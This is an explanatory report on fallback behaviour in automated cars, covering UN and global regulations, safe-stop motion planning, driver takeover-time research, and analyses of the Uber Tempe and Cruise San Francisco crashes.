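The two texts share a technical basis but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. A global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, adds that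 each country in this group should start a process to adopt some or all of the template, or explain in writing why it cannot.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object, and blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of them. GlobalAutoRegs lists 28 January 2027 as the expected date of entry into force.

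The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation No. 157 does. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Authorities review the safety case and audit how the company manages safety. After the vehicles go on sale, the company must monitor and report how they perform (UN News, 2026).

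The new rules have to cover both motorway cars and slow shuttles with standing passengers, and a braking limit written for the cars would make little sense for the shuttles. But this flexibility makes compliance harder to check. Anyone with a test track can check whether a car brakes at 4 m/s², while it takes experts to judge an argument hundreds of pages long. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained that nobody can yet measure the human benchmark. It has an interest in lighter rules, but it is probably right on this point.

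The name of the stopped state has also changed. Regulation No. 157 uses "minimum risk manoeuvre". By 2020, a UN group working on automated driving preferred "minimal", because the manoeuvre depends on the road and on the best solution available, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020). The 2026 rules use "mitigated risk condition", and late edits removed a leftover "minimal risk manoeuvre" from one of the tables, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). "Mitigated" implies only that the car has reduced the risk, not that it has reduced it as far as possible.

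The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user (a person who takes over on request) from features that do not. The January 2026 draft of the technical regulation required a car with a fallback user to keep checking that this person was "awake" and "correctly seated". The carmakers' alliance supported the principle but wanted definitions of both terms. "Awake" is a weaker requirement than it may appear, since a person can be awake but unaware of the traffic.

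The drafters discussed whether a car with no fallback user should meet a stricter standard for stopping, but did not settle it. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) sought to correct a suggestion in the draft guidance that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. It held that features with or without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe, lawful place after leaving the ODD. A few days later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, another proposal recommended deleting an explanation of how the two kinds of feature differ in their fallbacks, because the experts had not fully explored the question.

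The manufacturer largely decides where the car stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which the rules set when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking spot. These outcomes differ greatly in risk but can all satisfy the definition, so Smith's objection to J3016 applies here too.

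The missing definition matters when manufacturers report what has gone wrong. They must report cases in which a car needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on this item, points out that the text does not require them to report a car that reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or a conflict with other traffic on the way there. It also notes that the regulation does not define an unsafe place to stop. This remark can be read as a criticism of the rule or as a description of it.

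The gap may well remain. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changes to the fallback requirements and data recording among the final edits, but none to this item. Guidance cannot fill the gap by itself, because it may explain the rules but not add obligations. The World Forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

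Stops that lead to serious crashes would probably come to light anyway, because the draft technical regulation also made manufacturers report events in which someone needed medical attention or a vehicle had to be towed. But the driverless car that blocked an emergency vehicle in Austin had stopped and hit nobody, so a rule that counts only failures to stop would leave it out of the figures. Smith's "expected" condition would offer a workable test for such cases. Manufacturers could report every stop in a live lane that a working driving system could have avoided.

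### Keeping a stop within reach

A car that follows all these rules can still develop a fault in a bad place to stop, such as on a level crossing or in a narrow tunnel. Some motion planners prevent this by letting the car move on only when it already has a complete plan for stopping. Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed a well-known method of this kind.

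The planner works in short steps of, say, a tenth of a second. Let S be the set of stopped positions that the engineers accept. Let C(p, t) be the area of road that the car covers at time t if it follows plan p. Let O(t) be all the area that other road users could occupy at time t, given what the sensors detect and some assumptions about how people drive. The condition is then:

**Take the next step only if there is a plan p that begins with this step, ends in S at some time T, and has C(p, t) ∩ O(t) = ∅ for every t up to T.**

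The last part means that the two areas never overlap. In words, before the car drives on for another tenth of a second, it must have a plan to come to an acceptable stop afterwards, along a path that nobody else could block.

If the planner cannot find such a plan, the car follows the stopping plan it found one step earlier. That plan is still valid because O(t) already included everything that other road users might do in the meantime. A car that sets off with a valid plan therefore always has one, as long as the assumptions hold and its brakes and steering can carry out the plan. Safe Halt's emergency path uses the same idea.

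Some ordinary rules of good driving follow from the condition. If S excludes level crossings, the car will not enter one until there is room for it on the far side. The condition also ties speed to visibility. Suppose the car can detect a stationary obstacle 100 m ahead and takes half a second to react. Its speed v and its braking a must satisfy:

**0.5 × v + v² ÷ (2 × a) ≤ 100**

The highest safe speed is about 95 km/h with gentle braking at 4 m/s² and about 130 km/h with hard braking at 8 m/s². A manufacturer that wants every fallback to be gentle must therefore lower the car's top speed or buy better sensors.

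The planner can also rank stops, looking first for a plan that ends on the shoulder and using one that ends in the lane only when it finds none. Engineers could limit how long the car may drive when it can stop only in the lane, which would keep it out of long tunnels.

The weak point is O(t), because it depends on somebody's judgement of what other people might do. For example, a car following another at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs a gap of at least 15 m if both can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower reacts half a second late. This assumes that the car in front slows by braking. If it runs into a stationary lorry and stops dead, the follower needs its full stopping distance of 71 m. The planner could always keep 71 m, but on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

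Traffic from behind is harder still to plan for. Planners often leave out vehicles that follow in the same lane because the law usually makes those drivers responsible for keeping their distance. But an inattentive driver may still hit the automated car. The braking simulation that Brettin and colleagues describe concerned this danger.

Regulation No. 157 contains an assumption of this kind for lane changes. When the car detects nothing behind it in the next lane, it must still allow for a vehicle just beyond the range of its sensors, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On stretches of German motorway without a speed limit, a driver may legally be doing 200 km/h. A car travelling at 130 km/h would then face a closing speed of 70 km/h, having allowed for only 30 km/h. For a hard shoulder, the assumed speed is at most 80 km/h, which an ambulance on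 an emergency call might exceed.

If designers assume that any car in the next lane might swerve at any moment, O(t) soon covers the whole road, no stopping plan exists, and the automated car can never set off. They therefore have to exclude some things that occasionally happen, such as a driver going the wrong way. The 2026 rules ask manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the carmakers' alliance objected that nobody has said how to quantify this. Designers will have to choose a way themselves, because a planner needs one.

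The condition also stops applying at time T, when the car comes to rest. The engineers put a position in S because they expected it to be acceptable, but a quiet kerb becomes a bad place to stop when a fire engine needs to get past. Extending the condition beyond T would mean keeping the sensors and planner running after the stop and allowing the car to move again.

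## Handing control back to a driver

A level 3 car's fallback is for the driver to take over, so it works only if the driver responds well. Researchers have measured drivers' responses in more than a hundred experiments, nearly all in driving simulators.

### Three ways to time a takeover

Published takeover times range from under a second to more than 20 seconds, partly because researchers stop the clock at different moments:

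| Measure | What the driver does | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| First reaction | Looks at the road, then touches the wheel | Under 1 second, then under 2 |
| Time to take the controls | Steers or brakes on purpose | 2 to 4 seconds when a crash is close |
| Time until driving is stable | Steers smoothly, with a steady gaze | 35 to 40 seconds |

The first reaction is largely a reflex. Christian Gold and a colleague at the Technical University of Munich reported in 2014 that drivers given a five-second warning looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 seconds. With a seven-second warning, they took 0.9 and 1.8 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026) and noted that this stage takes about as long in easy situations as in hard ones. Its duration is therefore weak evidence of whether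 the driver understands what is happening.

Most studies report the second measure. They usually count a driver as having taken over once the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%, because smaller movements may only steady the car.

### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (*Take over!*, 2013) tested two warning times on 32 BMW employees in one of the company's simulators. The car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while the drivers did a distracting visual task. The experimenters had told them that the system was flawless and needed no watching. Then the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and a tone and a symbol signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without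 a warning.

| | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the crash | 167 m | 233 m |
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Strongest acceleration, on average | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| The same for people driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with more time reacted later, so they spent part of the extra two seconds deciding and the rest on the manoeuvre. Both groups braked and swerved much harder than people who had been driving all along. Only a few drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, though they could not have known that the next lane was empty. Three drivers in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

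The experiment provides fairly convincing evidence that people take over badly when they have not been watching the road, but much weaker evidence on whether seven seconds is better than five. Gold and colleagues could use data from only 28 of the drivers, whose average age was about 28, and the difference in acceleration between the two groups was not statistically significant. Liang and colleagues observe that seven seconds still became a common choice in later experiments, although Gold's results suggested that it may be too short.

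### How long driving takes to settle

In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues studied what happens after a driver takes over from the automation. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds, where the car drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a gently curving motorway. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes. On another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. On both drives, people drove by hand for a minute before the automation came back on.

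For the first ten seconds, drivers made few steering corrections. Merat and colleagues interpret this as a delay before people really began to steer, rather than as good control, because the corrections then rose sharply. The corrections settled after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time the car had gone more than a kilometre.

When inattention triggered the switch-off, the drivers' gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds, as might be expected when the system hands over the car just when the driver is least ready. But the switch-offs did deter inattention, and by the third, about half the drivers had learned to watch the road to keep the automation on.

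Those 40 seconds suggest that a driver who has responded within the 10 seconds allowed by UN Regulation No. 157 may still cope poorly with a second surprise. They don't measure crash risk, because nothing dangerous happened during them.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control when they can do so at their own pace. Their experiment, described in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. Nothing was blocking the road. The fastest takeover took 1.9 seconds and the slowest took 25.7 seconds, in which the car would travel about 800 m.

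Some of that spread reflects choice, because a person with no reason to hurry may finish reading a paragraph first. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, a later paper by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, put the typical effect of removing time pressure at 2.1 to 3.5 extra seconds, depending on what the driver was doing, which is too little to explain a time of 25.7 seconds. The requests also came every 30 to 45 seconds, so these drivers were far better prepared than someone who has been reading for an hour.

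*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, with 520 average takeover times from 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

A seven-second warning is much longer than the 2.72-second average, but each of the 520 figures behind that average is itself an average, which hides the slow people in that experiment. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), make this point in their slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, where they describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

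The shape of the distribution of takeover times also matters. Times can't be negative, but some people take very long, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.79 seconds. The table shows two curves fitted to those figures, a symmetric bell curve and a log-normal curve, which is commonly used for reaction times because it has a long slow tail.

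| Length of warning | Drivers still not in control, symmetric curve | Drivers still not in control, curve with a slow tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 22% | 18% |
| 7 seconds | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 seconds | 0.02% | 0.8% |

At ten seconds, the symmetric curve predicts that about one driver in 5,600 will be too late, and the skewed curve about one in 125. A manufacturer that checked only the average and the spread could underestimate the number of late drivers by a factor of about 45. The figures depend on the choice of curve, and an experiment with 30 people is too small to show which curve is right for the slowest drivers.

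Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and the spread rise together (a correlation of 0.82), so anything that slows the typical driver is likely to delay the slowest drivers even more.

### Phones, sleep and real roads

Holding a phone or tablet is one of the largest causes of delay when a driver takes back control. In Zhang and colleagues' within-study comparisons, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, compared with 0.29 seconds for a visual task that left the hands free. Much of the delay may therefore come from putting the device down, which is an argument for showing films and messages on the car's own screen, where the car can stop them.

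The evidence on sleep is thinner. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers, but this finding rests on a handful of studies, and closing your eyes is not the same as sleeping. Grogginess after waking can last for minutes, far longer than any warning time designers have seriously considered, so a driver who is allowed to sleep can't sensibly serve as the car's fallback.

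Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues' mostly simulated takeovers. The drivers in the manufacturers' vehicles were presumably trained testers who were supposed to be watching the road, so the result is closer to a best case than to a forecast for customers.

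Practice also helps. In one experiment, people took over about a second faster the second time. But the driver of a reliable car would rarely have to take over twice in the same week, so would get little of this practice.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

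| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
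| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. It then relied on assumptions, such as that a bicycle in a traffic lane will travel along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

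At 3.9 seconds the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). To stop in that distance it needed to brake at only:

**20² ÷ (2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 m/s²**

When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. Uber had also programmed it to suppress braking for one second in any emergency that called for very hard or very sudden braking, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to act, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

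Uber had designed the software to brake hard after that second only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. Otherwise, the software would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, whereas Gold's drivers had needed about two seconds to make a first deliberate movement.

Some simple arithmetic suggests what the rule cost. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres away and moving at 19.3 m/s. If it had braked at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set, from that moment, it would have reached her at:

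**√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s**

That is 29 km/h, compared with the 63 km/h at which it struck her. The real difference would have been smaller, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber's software limited how quickly braking could increase. But a pedestrian's chance of survival depends heavily on speed, so even part of that reduction would have improved hers.

The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have done better. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo was testing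 its own system, so the results probably overstate how well the braking would have worked.

### A backup that Uber assumed

With these systems off or suppressed, the operator was the only protection. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road, with her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. She had completed three weeks of training and driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

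Her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before impact, around when the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

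The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. That finding is fair, but it also shows how much Uber's design depended on attention that nothing in the car checked. A camera filmed the operator throughout, yet the company rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had previously put two people in each test car, and removing the second left the remaining operator with more to do and nobody to notice if their attention lapsed.

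People are bad at long, uneventful monitoring, as Bainbridge had argued decades earlier. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency" and criticised Uber for having no effective measures against it. Engineers would not accept a backup computer without a test of whether it was switched on, yet Uber accepted roughly that arrangement with a human backup.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It kept Volvo's safety systems active and changed its own software to retain an object's history after reclassifying it. The new software could also brake hard to make a collision less severe. Uber told the NTSB that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

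### Better warnings, or no need for the driver

One response to all this is to keep the driver as the fallback and make the handover better. The car can monitor the driver continuously and give more notice to someone who needs it. Liang and colleagues propose setting the length of each warning with a simple sum:

**warning time = predicted takeover time + buffer**

The buffer leaves time for the manoeuvre itself and covers errors in the prediction. Across the experiments compared, the warning times that researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

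Liang and colleagues conclude that takeover results improve as the warning grows beyond the time a driver needs, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver warned too early may look up, see nothing wrong, treat the request as a false alarm and go back to the phone.

The prediction is the difficult part. Sensors in the wheel and pedals already reliably indicate whether a driver is physically ready, but Liang and colleagues describe measurements of visual attention and mental state as still emerging. Relying on a predictor that is right on average would also repeat the old mistake, because its worst errors may well be for the slowest drivers.

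Sensor range and line of sight also limit how early a car can warn its driver. To give 40 seconds' warning at 130 km/h, the car must identify the problem from 1.4 km away. The radar on the Tempe car had a range of 180 m, which a car covers in five seconds at that speed. Newer sensors reach further, but none can detect a stationary car a kilometre away if it is behind a lorry or round a bend. A car can give ample notice of a motorway exit or of roadworks on its map, but it must respond to a tyre in the road by itself.

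The other response is to build a car that never needs the driver. After any single failure, such a car must still be able to brake, steer and find a reasonable place to stop, which requires duplicate equipment. One advantage over a car that waits for its driver is that the designer could test the whole fallback in advance, without guessing who will be in the seat or how long they have been asleep.

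Drivers can still interfere when a car stops by itself. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) reports four studies of such cars. Drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car had chosen, and this was the main reason they intervened. A driver who dislikes stopping in the lane might swerve towards a shoulder without checking the traffic beside the car. SAE's definitions allow a level 4 car to refuse such a takeover. Karakaya found that helping drivers to decide, based on the traffic in neighbouring lanes, can also reduce the risk of a collision.

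A handover makes more sense when there is plenty of notice, while sudden failures seem to strengthen the case for a fallback that doesn't involve the driver. A car could reasonably use both approaches, as long as it can stop acceptably if the driver doesn't respond. As the car becomes able to do this in more situations, the handover matters less for safety and becomes more of a convenience for people who want to finish the journey.

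### Cars that rely on a fallback driver in 2026

The best-known level 3 system in private cars was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which let drivers look away from the road in limited conditions. In *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Dnistran reported in January 2026 that Mercedes had temporarily dropped the system, which had reached American customers in late 2023 and was the only one of its kind for private cars in the country.

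WardsAuto reports that the American version worked only up to 40 mph (64 km/h), in California and Nevada. Mercedes told the outlet it had reconsidered how hard it is to certify such a system state by state and its value to customers. The limit had risen to 95 km/h elsewhere, but heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* explains that too few buyers wanted a system that had many restrictions and might require them to resume driving within seconds.

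That reaction is understandable, because the safety requirement to be ready to take over within ten seconds removes much of what people would be paying for. The driver can't sleep and would be unwise to become absorbed in work.

Mercedes has replaced Drive Pilot in the updated S-Class with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a level 2 system. It can steer, change lanes and handle city junctions, but the driver must supervise it throughout. In November 2026 it became the first system of its kind approved by Germany's vehicle authority (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich are due to get it in December, before a wider launch in the first half of 2027.

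A separate Mercedes system will allow hands-free driving at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) on approved American motorways from spring 2027, again under the driver's supervision, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. BMW's level 2 system will also do more on city and country roads in Germany from 2027, according to Chilton (2026) in *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year*.

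Level 2 systems depend on the driver more than Drive Pilot did. A level 3 car must detect its own limits and request that the driver take over, whereas the driver of a level 2 car may have to notice a mistake without any request. The operator in Tempe had a similar job, but had three weeks of training that customers don't get. Current cars do at least monitor their drivers and keep their emergency braking switched on.

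Level 2 is commercially attractive because the car can treat the driver as the backup at every moment, so it doesn't need the duplicate equipment of a fail-operational design. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes would mainly have to add redundant steering, braking and power to turn its new system into a level 3 one. The company plans a version that works at up to 81 mph (130 km/h), as well as a driverless level 4 system. Heise online reports that Mercedes has given no date for the return of level 3 and will almost certainly not offer it in the current S-Class.

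In a 2023 forecast cited by Karakaya, McKinsey predicted that cars at level 3 or above would make up between 4% and 20% of sales by 2030. Drive Pilot's withdrawal makes the upper end look doubtful. A motorway system that worked at 130 km/h would be far more useful than one for traffic jams, but the car would be travelling more than twice as fast when a driver who had been watching a film had to take over.

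## The Cruise pedestrian crash of October 2023

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so its software must choose and carry out the fallback. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then set off again to find a better place to stop, dragging the woman underneath it for about 6 metres (20 feet). She survived with severe injuries.

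Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise paid for both and redacted much of the technical part. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The times and speeds are probably still reliable, because they come largely from the car's own recordings and several reflect badly on Cruise.

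### The sequence

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand of two lanes, with a human-driven Nissan on its left. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The table shows times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | What happened | What the robotaxi's software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk. The robotaxi is doing 9 km/h and speeding up. | A pedestrian who will be out of its lane in time |
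| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. The robotaxi is doing 28 km/h. | A pedestrian who will not enter its lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it. | A pedestrian, but only intermittently |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right, at 31 km/h. | Occupied space ahead, of unknown type |
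| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 30 km/h. | A collision on the side of the car |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. | An anti-lock braking event |
| 1.78 | It stops. | A place where it should not stay |
| 1.83 | It moves off, reaching up to 12 km/h. | No person nearby to avoid |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is holding the car back. | A loss of traction |
| 5.8 | It begins to stop again. | Wheel speeds that do not match |
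| 8.8 | It comes to rest with a rear tyre on her legs. | |

Braking was the correct response, but it came too late, and the avoidable harm came when the car moved again after stopping. Some later summaries get this wrong. Tandon and colleagues, for example, describe what appears to be the same crash as one in which a sudden stop "caused more harm". The *Order of Suspension* (2023) from California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, gives the same order of events, with a slightly lower top speed of 7 mph (11 km/h) for the last movement.

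### Could the robotaxi have missed her?

The robotaxi's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately, and its predictions were consistent with a collision between them almost two seconds before it happened. But the planner checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, not whether they might hit each other or where she might end up if they did.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It added that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This second claim is hard to square with Exponent's own figures, which put the last chance to avoid her by braking at 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before contact. At that moment the robotaxi was travelling at 7.9 m/s and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 23 m from where it would hit her.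 To stop in that distance it had to brake at only:

**7.9² ÷ (2 × 23) ≈ 1.4 m/s²**

That is gentle braking. Even with half a second's delay, 1.6 m/s² would have been enough.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that before the collision, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking across its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the software to track a person through such a collision. They may have been right about the tracking, but a car can slow down for a pedestrian without predicting where a collision would throw them.

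### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After a collision, the collision detection subsystem in Cruise's software selected the car's response. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

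The software had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian just before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect the choice. The subsystem sorted objects into two groups, one for motor vehicles and other large objects and one for everything else. It treated everything in the second group as a possible person, including things it could not identify. The robotaxi therefore moved off after a collision that, under its own rules, it classed as one with a person.

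The critical error was in locating the impact. The subsystem inferred the location from where the object had been just before contact. By then the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors the subsystem relied on. They detected only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The recorded position was therefore wrong, and the subsystem placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

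A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, after which the car stays where it is. The software ranked side impacts as less severe and responded to them with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road. Cruise redacted its reasons for the distinction. One plausible reason is that a person hit by the front of a car may end up underneath it, while a person who strikes the side is more likely to fall clear.

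It also took a second error for the robotaxi to move again. The car had met the requirement for the manoeuvre as soon as it stopped, because it was already in the outermost lane, with only a bicycle lane between it and the kerb. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position. If the car had located the impact correctly, or if its map had been right, it would probably have stayed where it was instead of moving again after about a twentieth of a second.

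### The evidence that she was there

A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman (2024) suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car.

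The car's motion was also evidence. Its front wheel had bumped over something, and then one wheel spun while the car barely moved. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and not driven on without investigating.

The robotaxi stopped dragging the pedestrian because its software registered a fault in the car, not because it detected a person. One rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and when the accumulated difference grew large enough, the software entered a degraded mode that brought the car to a stop. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) in search of a place to pull over.

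Cruise also had remote assistance staff in Arizona, but they had no chance to prevent the movement. The robotaxi connected to them automatically within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. According to notes from a later internal review, one of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps.

### A good manoeuvre in the wrong case

Pulling over is a sensible response to a flat tyre, a failing sensor or a scrape with another car. It gets the vehicle out of traffic, as the usual rules for choosing a stopping place recommend. Under Cruise's own scale of faults, a car with a tolerable fault could finish its trip, one with a more serious fault pulled over, and only one that had lost its main driving system stopped quickly in its lane.

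All the faults on that scale were faults in the car. After the collision, the car could still drive normally, but its perception of the people around it had failed. It relied on that same perception to decide that pulling over was safe. Better perception of the road ahead would not have helped, because a planner that looks for obstacles in front of a car will not find someone already under it.

Koopman suggests that Cruise might have made its cars so quick to pull over in response to months of public complaints about robotaxis blocking the streets, though the published investigation gives no reason beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. The car's final position, with a tyre on the woman's legs, arguably met the usual definition of that condition because the car was stopped and stable.

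A simple comparison shows when a car should move after a collision without waiting for someone to check. Let *p* be the chance that a person is trapped, *H* the harm of moving if so, *r* the risk per minute of standing in the lane, and *t* the minutes until somebody has checked. Moving at once is better only if:

**p × H < r × t**

Suppose that dragging someone counts as 1 unit of harm, and that standing in a live motorway lane adds 0.001 units a minute. A slow city street might add 0.00002. These figures are invented, and they ignore any other risk of the move. The table gives the highest chance of a trapped person at which moving straight away still makes sense:

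| Invented figures | Check takes 10 minutes | Check takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Slow city street | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Motorway lane | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The value of *p* has to include the chance that the software is wrong about the collision. Suppose that when it reports a side impact with what may be a person, it is right 98% of the time, which is accurate by ordinary standards. In the other 2% of cases the impact is frontal, and in half of those the person is trapped under the car. The chance of a trapped person is then 1 in 100, which is 50 times too high to justify moving off on a city street, even if the check takes ten minutes.

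The table also shows the value of a quick check. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone who might be underneath, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified even under pressure to clear the road. In this case, a remote worker with access to the left side camera could have seen the woman's legs. When the cameras are damaged or don't cover the area under the car, someone may have to go and look, as a human driver would.

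Wheel slip and jolts are useful signals because a car can detect them without lidar tracking or a map. A designer could let them override the car's other software, so that a car that has bumped over something stays where it is. Cruise's wheel-speed check had a somewhat similar effect by accident, but only after the car had been moving for four seconds.

### The recall and the opposite mistake

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem. Cruise said that with this update the robotaxi "would have remained stationary" on 2 October, but did not explain in the filing what the update changed.

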